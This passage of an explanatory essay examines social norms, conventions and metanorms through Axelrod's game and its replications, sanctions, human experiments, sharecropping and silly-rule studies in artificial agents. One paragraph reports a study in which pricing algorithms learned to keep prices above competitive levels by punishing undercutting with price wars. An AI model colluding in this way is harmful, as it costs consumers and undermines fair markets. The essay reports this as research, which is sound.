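After that, a lone punisher cannot restore the norm. If the other 19 agents always defect, they defect 76 times in a generation. A fully vengeful agent sees about half of these defections and loses 76 units by punishing them, while each defector loses only 18 units from that agent's punishments.

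Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with low levels of both, and one with a norm of cooperation. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the long run. In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (2015), Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues ran the game ten times for a million generations each, and the norm collapsed every time.

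### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. In his metanorms game, agents can punish an agent that sees a defection and does not punish it. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices this failure with the same probability *S* and punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher again loses 2 points, and the agent it punishes loses 9.

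We can apply the sanction condition to an agent deciding whether to punish. An agent that doesn't punish avoids a loss of 2 but faces an expected penalty of 18 × 9 × *SV*, or 162*SV*. If everyone else is fully vengeful, punishing gives the better expected payoff whenever *S* is above 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. Agents therefore have a reason to punish nearly every defection they see.

All five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm ended in cooperation after 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo repeated the experiment with 1,000 runs of a million generations each. The norm nearly always held after 100 generations but had usually collapsed by the end. Mahmoud and colleagues put the share of collapsed runs at nearly 70 per cent.

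The metanorm fails because it suppresses defection so well that vengeful agents lose their advantage. Timid agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and an agent that notices such a defection can ignore it with little risk. When boldness reaches zero, nobody defects, so vengeful agents do no better or worse than forgiving ones. Vengefulness can then fall by chance, and if a bold mutant appears while it is low, the norm collapses.

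Other changes to the game also altered the outcome:

| Version of the metanorms game | Generations | Outcome | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | Norm holds in all 5 runs | Axelrod |
| Original, for longer | 1,000,000 | Norm collapses in nearly 70% of runs | Galan and Izquierdo |
| Both costs of punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | 200,000 | Norm soon collapses | Galan and Izquierdo |
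| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | 200,000 | Norm holds in almost all runs | Galan and Izquierdo |
| Winners of random pairings leave copies | 200,000 | Norm soon collapses in nearly all runs | Galan and Izquierdo |
| Agents leave one copy each when all score zero | 1,000,000 | Norm collapses in 13% of runs | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Mutation rate of 0.1% | 1,000,000 | Norm collapses in 40% of runs | Mahmoud and colleagues |
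| Mutation rate of 0.01% | 1,000,000 | Norm holds in all runs | Mahmoud and colleagues |

Surprisingly, a stronger temptation to defect protects the norm. When everyone is fully vengeful, selection favours defecting if the defector does better than the others. A defector gets 3 − 171*S* on average, and each of the others gets −1 − 2*S*, counting the harm from the defection and the expected loss from punishing it. Defectors therefore do better when *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. Increasing the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 raises this limit to 11/169, or 6.5 per cent. Agents then defect often enough, and visibly enough, for others to notice who fails to punish.

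A detail of the program explains the gap between 70 and 13 per cent. When nobody defects, all agents score zero, so the average and standard deviation are also zero. Every agent then counts as exceptionally successful and leaves two copies, and the program deletes half the copies at random. Mahmoud and colleagues had each agent leave one copy in this case, which removed much of the random drift in vengefulness.

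Galan and Izquierdo argue that a million generations is not necessarily too long to matter to a real society, because the model does not fix how long a generation is. Their objection to the payoffs is more damaging, because it does not depend on very long runs. In a single round, an agent can gain 3 by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People may complain to a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they seldom complain to everyone who let the lateness pass. When the penalties for failing to punish were lighter, the norm soon collapsed.

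*The evolution of metanorms* (2009) replicated and extended the model and reached a more favourable view of it. Its results generally supported Axelrod's, but went against his suggestion that the metanorm works only if agents are as ready to punish non-punishers as defectors. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that a norm could last without this link, since agents that followed the norm but left its enforcement to others would do better than those that enforced it.

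### Repairs to the model

Axelrod's program removes unsuccessful agents and copies successful ones. Nobody can do that on a network where the agents belong to different owners, so Mahmoud and colleagues had agents change their own behaviour instead.

Mahmoud and colleagues first let each agent copy the traits of the highest-scoring agent. This sustained the norm for 100 rounds but not for a million. The top scorer is often an agent that ignored a defection and wasn't punished for it, and ignoring defections stops being an advantage when everyone does it. They compare this to a class that copies the one student who cheated in an exam without being caught. When agents instead copied a randomly chosen agent with an above-average score, the norm held in every run.

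The norm collapsed again when the agents had more realistic knowledge. In Axelrod's game, an agent can punish another for ignoring a defection that it did not see itself. If it has to see both the defection and the failure to punish, and the two sightings are independent, the expected penalty for failing to punish falls from 162*SV* to 162*S*²*V*. Even when everyone is fully vengeful, punishing is worthwhile only if *S* is above 1/9. Timid agents defect mostly when the risk of being seen is lower than that, so their defections go unpunished.

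The most successful repair has agents learn from their own experience. Each agent keeps separate totals for what it gained or lost by defecting, what it lost by punishing others, and what it lost for failing to punish. An agent with a below-average score changes its boldness and vengefulness by 1/7 each. It lowers its boldness if it has lost more than it gained by defecting, and raises it otherwise. It lowers its vengefulness if it has lost more by punishing than for failing to punish, and raises it otherwise. Occasionally it picks new traits at random. With this rule, the norm held in every run of a million rounds, even when agents had to see the original defection.

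Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the small steps, which keep one lucky agent from changing the whole population. The rule also favours punishment, since a below-average agent becomes more vengeful even when it has lost nothing either way. Agents still have to know the average score, which may be hard to learn on an open network. Mahmoud and colleagues also kept Axelrod's heavy penalties for failing to punish, so their experiments do not answer Galan and Izquierdo's objection to the payoffs.

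### Heckathorn's six strategies

Axelrod's agents can punish or do nothing, but people can also resist a norm. Heckathorn separated two decisions that a member of a group faces: whether to contribute, and what to do about the contributions of others. Villatoro and colleagues list the six strategies that result:

| Strategy | Contributes? | Attitude to others |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Yes | Presses them to contribute |
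| Private cooperation | Yes | Leaves them alone |
| Compliant opposition | Yes | Defends their right to refuse |
| Hypocritical cooperation | No | Presses them to contribute |
| Full defection | No | Leaves them alone |
| Full opposition | No | Resists any norm that would compel contributions |

Hypocritical cooperation makes sense in the ten-member linear example of the previous section, where a member loses 0.2*c* by contributing and gains 0.8*c* whenever someone else contributes. Any member who would lose less than 0.8*c* by getting someone else to contribute should do so, but still has no reason to contribute personally.

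Pressing others can therefore be worthwhile even when contributing is not. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing norms was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following them. He suggested that hypocrisy could help collective action begin and continue. If each of ten hypocrites presses the other nine hard enough, all ten will contribute.

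Four of the six strategies can occur in Axelrod's game. An agent with high boldness and high vengefulness, for example, is a hypocrite that defects and punishes others for defecting. When Mahmoud and colleagues turned off mutation in the metanorms game, some runs ended with populations made up entirely of hypocrites. They kept defecting despite the punishment because selection had already eliminated the alternatives.

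The game leaves out both kinds of opposition, so its predictions about enforcement are too optimistic. Full opposition is reasonable in the altruist's dilemma. In the previous section's example, a norm of contributing left each member 0.5*c* worse off, so a member would give up as much as that to prevent it.

Rewards can also turn members against contributing. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) reports simulations in which members sometimes competed for rewards. Under some conditions, they developed norms that discouraged contributions. For example, if a firm gives a bonus only to its most productive worker, the others may press that worker to slow down.

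### Cheaper sanctions

Researchers who model agents have looked for sanctions that avoid the burden of direct punishment. Reputation is one of the least burdensome. Villatoro and colleagues note that it requires only communication, which most models treat as using few or no resources. A reputation can also carry over from one norm to another, as when a person known for recycling gets privileges in other parts of neighbourhood life.

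In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 by defecting once against a cooperating partner. Suppose it then has ten more meetings, each with a different partner, and any partner who has heard a report of the defection refuses to cooperate. If both then defect, the agent gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got from mutual cooperation, so it loses 2. One such meeting only offsets the original gain, so the report deters defection if it reaches more than one of the ten partners.

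Partners lose nothing by refusing to cooperate, since defecting brings a higher payoff in any single meeting. It is harder to make sure that they refuse only those who deserve it. A partner who refuses a known defector may look like a defector to anyone who has not heard about the earlier defection, and false reports can lead partners to punish agents that did nothing wrong.

Another approach is to state the norm while punishing. A target who receives only a penalty isn't told what it was for and may take it for hostility. Andrighetto, Villatoro and colleagues studied punishment combined with a message that the act had broken a norm, and reported that this promoted cooperation more than punishment alone. Adding the message takes little effort, and the target can learn from it both which action to avoid and what other members think people ought to do.

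An internalized norm can be enforced even when nobody else notices the offence. Villatoro and colleagues quote Coleman's account, in which people who have internalized a norm sanction their own actions. If an offender feels guilt worth *h*, the sanction condition becomes *qf* + *h* > *g*. The guilt is not multiplied by *q*, because offenders always know what they did. In the shared yard, guilt worth more than 2 would meet this condition even if nobody was ever caught.

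Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, programmed a form of guilt into simulated vehicles at a junction. A vehicle with the right of way compares its own accumulated costs with those of the vehicle that has to wait. If the waiting vehicle's costs are higher by more than a set threshold, the first vehicle subtracts a guilt penalty from the value of going first. For example, if its own costs are 2, the other vehicle's are 10 and the threshold is 3, the excess is 5, and a vehicle with a guilt setting of ½ subtracts 2.5. The penalty builds up each time this happens, until the vehicle gives way.

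This guilt is about unequal outcomes, and it leads vehicles to give up a right they have under the traffic rule. It improved both total welfare and fairness in the simulations, but these assumed that vehicles know one another's costs. Programming guilt into an agent also requires control over its design. On a platform where other people's agents feel no guilt, an agent that does could lose out to them.

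### How people respond to risk and punishment

In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) studied norms in 286 people over 30 days. On each of 28 days, participants joined a new group of six and received 100 points each. If the group gave up at least 300 points, everyone kept what they had left. If not, each member risked losing all their remaining points for that day. The probability of this loss was 90 per cent for half the experiment and 60 per cent for the other half.

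The game is more like lifting a boat than a prisoner's dilemma. If the other five give 50 points each, a sixth person who also gives 50 keeps 50 for certain, while one who gives nothing keeps an average of 10 under the higher risk and 40 under the lower one. "Give 50" is therefore self-enforcing, though by a much smaller margin when the risk is lower. "Give nothing" is also self-enforcing, since one person cannot reach 300 points alone.

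Average contributions were 52 points under the higher risk and 48 under the lower one. This small difference raised the share of groups that reached the threshold from 48 per cent under the lower risk to 75 per cent under the higher one.

The researchers also measured the norm's strength with an index that was higher when members' expectations agreed with one another, matched what people did and thought, and specified a narrow range of acceptable contributions. The index averaged 0.80 under the higher risk and 0.72 under the lower one, compared with 0.42 for random answers.

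On the last day, participants could punish once. They assigned an average of 6.2 points of punishment to people who had given less than 50, 2.3 to those who had given exactly 50 and 2.0 to those who had given more. Giving less than 50 instead of exactly 50 therefore brought 3.9 extra points of punishment, and this difference would deter someone from giving too little. Participants expected low contributors to receive 7.0 points, slightly more than they did.

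Participants punished only after all the contributions had been made, so they could not have been trying to improve their own future payoffs. This timing also means we cannot tell from the experiment whether punishment would have raised contributions. Participants gave about 50 points a day for four weeks without punishment, which is easier to explain if the norm was self-enforcing.

Szekely and colleagues also asked participants how much they would give in different kinds of group:

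| | Most members think everyone should give less than 50 | Most members think everyone should give at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most members give less than 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most members give at least 50 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

Participants responded more to what others thought people should give than to what others gave. Learning that most members of a group gave little but thought everyone should give more raised contributions by about 15 points. These members would resemble Heckathorn's hypocrites if they also pressed others to give. The result supports stating a norm while punishing, since it suggests that the message alone can change behaviour.

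The norm weakened slowly when the risk fell. On the first day after the risk fell from 90 to 60 per cent, participants gave 49.3 points, compared with 46.7 in the other session, where the risk had been 60 per cent from the start. Their contributions then fell by about a third of a point each day. When the risk rose, contributions reached the higher level at once. Szekely and colleagues take this as evidence that strong norms resist change. But they ran the two orders in separate sessions three months apart, and 20 people left one session while 3 left the other, so differences between the sessions may explain some of the result.

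They suggest that a group may need enforcement most after the danger has receded, because its norm starts to weaken then. Enforcement makes sense as long as contributing is still worthwhile. If the risk of loss fell below 50 per cent, members of a group in which nobody contributed would keep more than 50 points on average, so enforcing the old norm would make them all worse off.

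## Norms that mix the two classes, and whether to keep the distinction

In the 30-day experiment, the norm "give 50 points" was self-enforcing, like a convention. But the amount was not arbitrary, because six equal contributions had to reach 300 points.

A norm can be self-enforcing without being arbitrary because the two tests from the second section, for arbitrariness and temptation, are independent. Their answers can combine in four ways:

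| | No target gains by breaking the rule alone | Some target gains by breaking the rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The direction is arbitrary** | Drive on the left (conventional) | Wear an uncomfortable uniform that benefits nobody (mixed) |
| **The direction matters** | Use the better of two technical standards (mixed) | Do not drop litter (essential) |

### A better and a worse standard

Suppose programs can exchange messages in an old format or a new one. Each program gets a payoff of 2 from an exchange in the old format, 3 from an exchange in the new one, and 0 if the two programs use different formats. When all programs use the same format, none gains by switching on its own, so a rule requiring either format is self-enforcing. But every program does better when all of them use the new format.

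The new format is the better choice only once more than 40 per cent of the population uses it, according to the formula in the third section. Suppose that converting a program reduces its payoff by 20. If everyone converts on the same day, each program makes up this loss after 20 exchanges. A program that converts alone loses 20 and then another 2 in every exchange. A population stuck on the old format therefore needs an agreed date for the change, as Sweden had in 1967, but no permanent penalty, because no program would gain by switching back afterwards.

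Whether such a standard counts as a convention depends on how strictly we read "arbitrary". *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) includes industrial and technological standards among economic conventions, along with forms of money and accounting rules. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) requires only that a convention be one of several equilibria, even if people prefer some of them to others. On that looser reading, both formats are conventions.

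The strict reading is still useful to a designer. If two formats are equally good, the designer can let chance decide between them. But if one gives each program a payoff of 3 and the other a payoff of 2, leaving the choice to chance could reduce every program's payoff by a third.

### The battle of the sexes

People can also agree that they need a common rule but disagree about which one. Suppose two firms must choose a shared format, and each prefers the one its own staff already know:

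| | Second firm: format A | Second firm: format B |
|---|---|---|
| First firm: format A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First firm: format B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Both A-A and B-B are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, the firms have no shared rule and each picks its own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then match in only 4 of 9 cases, and each gets 2/3 on average. A firm gets 1 even when it has to use the other's format, so both firms do better under either rule than under none.

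Once format A is established, the second firm has no reason to break the rule, but it has good reason to campaign for a different one. A penalty for non-compliance is therefore unnecessary. If the firms could alternate between formats, each would average 1.5.

Coleman's description of essential norms does not fit this case, because it is in the second firm's interest to follow the rule. But the rule also fails the strict test of arbitrariness, since switching to format B would change both firms' payoffs. It is arbitrary only to an outsider, for whom the combined payoff is 3 either way. Southwood and Eriksson count the solutions to such games as conventions.

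### Sharecropping

In sharecropping, a tenant farms someone else's land and pays with a share of the crop. Anagnou and Salge explain that the arrangement is common partly because it spreads the risk of a failed harvest between landowner and tenant. A tenant on a fixed rent would owe the full amount even after a drought. But the need to share risk does not determine whether the landowner gets a half or a third, and the Indian villages in the third section settled on different shares despite similar soil and rainfall.

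The pattern also appears in the United States. Young reports in his dictionary entry that over half of farm contracts in Illinois in the late twentieth century specified fixed shares. More than 90 per cent of those gave the landlord a half, two-fifths or a third.

Young models the choice of terms as a battle of the sexes game with a compromise option. Contract A gives the landlord 5 and the tenant 1, contract B gives each of them 3, and contract C gives the landlord 1 and the tenant 5. If they choose different contracts, both get nothing. Each contract is self-enforcing once it is customary, and none is better for both sides than another.

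Young's learning rule from the third section includes occasional random choices, and it favours the compromise because it takes more of them to upset that custom than the others. Under contract A, tenants get so little that they would do better to ask for C once more than a sixth of landlords happened to offer it. Under contract B, more than three-eighths of one side would have to offer a different contract before the other side had a reason to follow. An even split could therefore become common even if nobody cares about fairness.

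Customary shares save people the trouble of bargaining, but Young notes that they also keep people from adapting a contract to their circumstances. For example, a tenant who could easily survive a bad year might be willing to take on more of the risk in return for a larger share.

The shares may also not settle how much each party earns. *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2016) points out that earlier village studies had not established whether uniform shares led to uniform returns. Half the crop is worth more on rich soil than on poor soil, and people who agree on the customary half could still bargain over who pays for seed.

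Sharecropping combines several rules that we should classify separately. "Divide the crop" meets a real need. "Give the landlord half" is a local custom that neither side gains by abandoning alone. "Do not hide part of the crop before dividing it" is an essential norm, because a tenant who breaks it keeps more of the crop at the landlord's expense.

### Costly rules that benefit nobody

Young's 1996 article gives dress codes as another example of self-enforcing conventions, and some of them are. A person who wants to look like everyone else in the office has no reason to wear shorts where the others wear suits. But suppose everyone in the office finds suits uncomfortable and would gain 3 units a day by wearing something else if nobody minded. The choice of suits is still arbitrary, because another equally uncomfortable uniform would have worked as well, but now everyone is tempted to break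 the rule. The rule will last only if the expected penalty, such as a manager's disapproval, is greater than 3 units a day.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if one person's obedience brings no direct material payoff to anyone else, and "important" if it does. They emphasize that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. A rule that people must cover their heads in public is silly by this definition. A rule that people must drive on the left is important because one driver's compliance protects others, even though the choice of side is arbitrary.

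The main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they decorate only with dark feathers and keep warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. The one man who makes much longer arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialize with the rest of the village.

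Like the table manners in the second section, such rules are hard for Coleman's theory to explain because they have no obvious externality to limit. We could count the other villagers' offence as an externality, but they would hardly take offence without a norm about feathers, so the norm would have created the interest that was supposed to explain it.

Punishment is another explanation. According to Anagnou and Salge, Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences. This fits the sanction condition in the previous section, which does not depend on whether the rule benefits the group. If people punish offenders and also punish anyone who fails to punish them, a group can maintain a rule about feathers as firmly as a rule about litter. Which behaviour a group enforces depends on historical accident, so customs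 differ between groups.

An enforced norm is arbitrary only if a different rule would meet the group members' interests equally well. Boyd and Richerson's result concerns only which rules a group can sustain, so it doesn't make every enforced norm arbitrary. A street's residents could in principle punish people for using the bin, but that rule would serve them less well than the norm against litter because it would leave the street dirty.

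### How sanctions change the game

Bicchieri argued that norms can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with several equilibria. In the shared yard, suppose a neighbour who carries rubbish to the bin also scolds the other for dropping it. The scolding costs the offender 3 and the scolder nothing, and a neighbour who drops rubbish never scolds. The payoffs become:

| | Second neighbour: carry and scold | Second neighbour: drop |
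|---|---|---|
| First neighbour: carry and scold | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First neighbour: drop | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other neighbour carries and scolds, carrying gives a payoff of 3 and dropping gives 2. If the other drops rubbish, carrying gives 0 and dropping gives 1. A clean yard and a dirty yard are now both equilibria, as in an assurance game.

This happens because the penalty depends on what other people do. If a landlord imposed the same penalty of 3 for every offence, only the clean yard would be an equilibrium. So when members enforce a norm themselves, they need to be confident that others will keep it, but a reliable outside authority can remove that need.

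Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. A seller could have gained by undercutting the others, but the algorithms learned to sanction undercutting with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

High-frequency trading firms race to react faster than their rivals, and no firm can punish another for being fast. A new fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Anagnou and Salge argue that without sanctions this race can only end at the highest speed that technology allows.

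Sanctions do not change the class of the norm in the yard, because the temptation test excludes them. Without the scolding, people would gain by dropping rubbish. The scolding does, however, affect the decision people face. Someone who expects the neighbours to carry their rubbish and scold anyone who drops it has the same reason to comply as a driver on a road where everyone keeps left.

A norm changes class if the underlying interests change. If wrappers dissolved harmlessly within seconds, littering would no longer harm anyone, but residents might continue to punish it out of habit. The norm against littering, once essential, would then be a burdensome rule that benefits nobody.

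### How a convention gains normative force

A change in incentives can also tempt people to break a convention. *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)* (Przepiorka, Szekely and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people come to feel they ought to follow a convention, and whether this feeling keeps them following it when the economic incentives change.

Their experiment used a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit the whole group. Suppose three people each get 10 if anyone volunteers and nothing otherwise, and each volunteer loses 4. As in the game of chicken, each would volunteer only if nobody else did. The group might take turns, which gives each person an average of 8.7, or always rely on the same person, who then gets 6 while the others get 10.

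If volunteering came to lower the payoff of one of the three by only 1, taking turns would lower the group's total payoff by an average of 3 per round, whereas relying on that person every round would lower it by 1. The group would abandon turn-taking if it cared only about its total payoff, but might keep it if its members had come to think of it as the right thing to do.

Przepiorka and colleagues recorded what participants thought people should do, what they believed others thought, and whether they approved of others' behaviour. Even within a short laboratory session, conventions gained normative force and became resistant to changes in incentives. They were more resistant when they produced equal outcomes and when the change in incentives was fairly small. A convention that starts as a way to coordinate can therefore gain some of the support that an essential norm needs.

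Southwood and Eriksson suggest several reasons why this might happen. Once people drive on the left, driving on the right endangers them, so it falls under a general norm against risking other people's lives. People also make plans that rely on a convention, and those who would lose from a breach gain an interest in having a say over what others do. With a custom such as passing the port to the left at an Oxford college, familiarity may be enough.

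The way people teach rules may also contribute. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes experiments in which each generation of participants taught the next. The first generation learned only that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable. By the fourth, participants thought the action was forbidden and that people who did it would be punished. Teachers had increasingly left out the explanation and passed on only a command, such as "Don't eat the purple berries!", which learners took to be a rule.

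### Whether silly rules are useful

Arbitrary rules may also help a group enforce its useful ones. Young writes that a guest who eats peas with their fingers harms nobody, but the other guests may doubt that they can rely on this person in more important matters. He adds that etiquette gives people practice in following norms and disciplining those who do not. Two studies of artificial agents explored similar ideas.

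Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what members of a group learn from watching one another enforce rules. In their model, two group members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 otherwise, but neither gains nor loses under a silly rule. Punishers give up a small amount in each meeting to signal that they will punish, and anyone can leave the group and receive 0.

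If we ignore the burden of signalling, membership is worthwhile only when more than half the members are punishers, but members do not know the true share. Silly rules let them find out at little risk. If there are nine silly rules for every important one, a member sees ten signals for each meeting in which they have something to lose.

The researchers simulated groups of 100 in which 60 per cent were punishers. Members started with a correct estimate of that share but little confidence in it, as if each had seen only two bystanders. Seeing one bystander fail to punish would lower such a member's estimate from 60 to 40 per cent, but it would lower the estimate of a member who had seen 50 bystanders only to 59 per cent. When signalling placed little burden on members, about 75 per cent of the groups with nine silly rules for each important one survived for the equivalent of 250 important meetings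 per member, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members.

When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, everyone was better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. The rules therefore helped members judge whether the group was worth staying in, rather than simply holding it together.

When members already had a confident and correct estimate of the share of punishers, silly rules did only harm. With 60 per cent punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average under an important rule. Each member is the victim half the time, so a member gains 0.1 on average from each meeting under an important rule. With nine silly rules for every important one, a punisher has to signal ten times for each gain of 0.1, so membership is worthwhile only if each signal reduces its payoff by less than 0.01. In simulations where each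 signal reduced the payoff by 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members.

The model includes the burden of signalling but not the burden of obeying, because the potential rule-breakers are outsiders. It therefore supports arbitrary rules that are easy to obey more than it supports rules that require uncomfortable suits.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that silly rules help agents that have to learn how to punish. Eight agents moved around a grid and ate berries worth 4 points each. A pink berry poisoned the agent that ate it after a delay of 100 steps, and from then on each berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry had poisoned them.

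Some populations had no taboo. In others, eating pink berries was taboo, and eating one marked the agent with a colour that only the other agents could see. Any of them could then punish the marked agent, which lost 35 points while the punisher gained 15. A third group of populations had this taboo and a second one on a harmless berry.

Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous pink berries. Agents with a taboo on those berries did, and agents with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, learned faster and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues explain that punishing an offender takes the same skill whichever rule the offender broke, so the second taboo gave agents more practice at punishing. Once agents punished offences quickly and reliably, others could learn which berries to avoid.

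The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Each punishment lowers that total by 20 points, and avoiding a harmless berry may waste time. The rewards for punishing also removed the problem of second-order free riding, which real groups would still have to solve. The experimenters chose the taboos themselves, so the study does not explain how silly rules arise.

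The two studies use "important" differently. In the berry experiment, poison harms only the agent that eats it, so the taboo limits no externality and is not an essential norm in Coleman's sense. It is closer to good advice that the group enforces, like the rule about purple berries.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI system should distinguish silly rules from important ones when it learns norms by observing people. Otherwise it might expect rules about speeding to vary from place to place as much as rules about dress. When it cannot follow every rule, it might also treat them all as equally important, although people would usually prefer it to break the silly ones.

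Silly rules are also useful for testing language models, because a newly invented rule is unlikely to be in their training data. *Reading the Room* (2026) used 48 such rules, some based on instructions like writing more than 400 words. Models had to infer the rules from how a community responded.

### Do norms and conventions differ in kind?

Coleman treated conventional norms as one class of norm. Southwood and Eriksson argue that norms and conventions are different kinds of thing, even though people often have both at once. They reject Lewis's view that every convention is a socially enforced norm. They also reject the view that some norms are special kinds of convention, and list Coleman among its supporters. Their argument has three premises:

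- **Obligation:** a norm exists only if many members of a group accept that people must act in a certain way. A convention does not require this.
- **Behaviour:** a convention exists only if people generally follow it. A norm can exist even if they do not.
- **Desire:** a convention exists only if people generally want to follow it as long as others do. A norm does not require this.

The example given for the premise about obligation is a group of friends who meet for lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon. Another place or time would have worked just as well. But the friends hate obligations and would stop enjoying the lunches if anyone felt required to come, so their convention could not survive as a norm.

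This is a convincing counterexample to Lewis, but it does not affect Coleman's conventional norms. For Coleman, a norm exists only when a group agrees that other people have a right to control an action, and the friends have not given one another that right. The example is more awkward for anyone who defines a norm as a rule that people follow and expect one another to follow, since the lunches fit that definition. But the two tests give the same results whether we call the lunches a norm or only a convention.

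To support the premise about behaviour, Southwood and Eriksson imagine that everyone in Moldova disapproves of urinating in public swimming pools, but many people secretly do it. A critic could reply that the real norm is to disapprove of urinating in pools, and that people do follow this norm. Southwood and Eriksson answer that people object mainly to the urinating, and would object to someone's failure to disapprove only because they object to the urinating itself.

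The rule against urinating in pools is essential by both tests, because a swimmer who breaks it saves a trip to the toilet but dirties the water for everyone else. Like the Ik's norm of sharing in the first section, it is a problem for definitions that require general compliance, but not for Coleman's.

The premise about desire is more controversial. Southwood and Eriksson imagine that Australians accept a norm against nudity on the beach although all of them secretly want to go naked. An economist might reply that people who keep their swimsuits on must prefer to do so on balance, because they want to avoid disapproval. Southwood and Eriksson allow that people may have some desire to avoid disapproval, but insist that these people could still prefer nudity overall. They deny that people must desire whatever they are motivated to do.

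The disagreement is therefore partly about what it means to prefer something, but it makes little difference to the temptation test. These Australians would undress if there were no sanctions or guilt, so the norm resembles the rule about uncomfortable suits.

Southwood and Eriksson also think that norms and conventions have different functions. Conventions help people coordinate, while norms make people accountable to one another by giving them a recognized right to determine how others behave. This is very close to Coleman's definition of a norm. Their objection would apply to Coleman if he had meant that a conventional norm is just a convention. On Tajima's reading, convention supplies only the content of such a norm, so the norm can still create the accountability that Southwood and Eriksson consider essential.

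### Mackie's reply

The political theorist Gerry Mackie concluded in 2018 that the sharp distinction between social norms and conventions is untenable. He had run into frequent difficulties and confusion when he tried to apply it to actual practices and teach it to students and practitioners.

Mackie counts a rule as a social norm if members of the relevant group believe that it is typical among them and that they approve of it. Many greetings meet this condition, although they solve coordination problems. Mackie argues that Southwood and Eriksson reach the opposite conclusion because their idea of a norm is too moralized. He recommends returning to a version of Ullmann-Margalit's division between norms of coordination and norms of cooperation, while allowing for other kinds.

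The charge that Southwood and Eriksson moralize social norms is only partly fair. They distinguish social norms from moral ones, and their examples include passing the port and addressing strangers in French as *vous*. But their account requires people to think that they must follow a norm and that others may hold them to it. A person can approve of a handshake without holding beliefs that strong.

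The two sides are also answering somewhat different questions. The lunches at Imelda's Inn show that a convention could exist without any social pressure. Mackie was trying to classify actual practices, where approval and disapproval also affect coordination. One can accept the example and still find the distinction unhelpful in practice.

Mackie's reply leaves Coleman's division mostly intact, since norms of coordination and cooperation correspond closely to conventional and essential norms. But it counts against the claim by Villatoro and colleagues that conventional norms emerge without any threat of punishment. People can face social pressure to follow a conventional norm even when the norm doesn't depend on that pressure. For example, a driver on the wrong side of the road can expect angry shouts and perhaps a fine, though the danger of a crash would be enough to keep most people on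 the correct side.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. In *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) agree that social norms differ from Lewis's conventions, but deny that attitudes are enough to create a norm. They argue that people create a norm by expressing support for it to one another, often without words, much as legislators make a law by voting. This account concerns how norms arise, so it does not conflict with classifying them by who gains and who loses from an action.

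### Young's gradations

Young objects to the dichotomy for a different reason. He says other writers, including Coleman, separate self-enforcing conventions from norms that people back with sanctions. He thinks this doesn't work because responses to violations vary by so many degrees that it is hard to say where conventions end and norms begin. Someone who wears a hat to dinner may get a disapproving look, someone who pushes into a queue may face outrage, and someone who fails to avenge a murdered brother may be cast out by the family.

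He uses "norm" for all of them and instead distinguishes three reasons norms persist: the wish to coordinate, the threat of disapproval or punishment, and internalization. A norm can depend on more than one of these. Someone may wait in a queue partly to avoid complaints and partly because pushing in would feel wrong.

This is a strong objection to classifying norms by how severely people punish violations, but a weaker one to Coleman's division, which depends on whether the targets' interests oppose the norm. Under his division, a rule can be essential even if nobody punishes those who break it, and the police can enforce a conventional one.

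Interests also vary by degree. In the earlier example, the new message format could have a payoff of 3 and the old one 2.99, a difference too small for anyone to care about. A norm's targets also differ in how much they gain by breaking it. Most drivers gain nothing by leaving their own side of the road, but a driver who can see that a bend is clear might save a second by cutting across it. People in a hurry are more tempted to jump a queue than people with the afternoon free.

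Estimating how many targets would gain by breaking a rule, and how much, is therefore often more informative than assigning the rule to a class. A rule that one target in a hundred is tempted to break may need no enforcement if the others can tolerate an occasional breach, but it may need a lot of enforcement if a single breach can kill someone.

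## Essential norms among language-model agents

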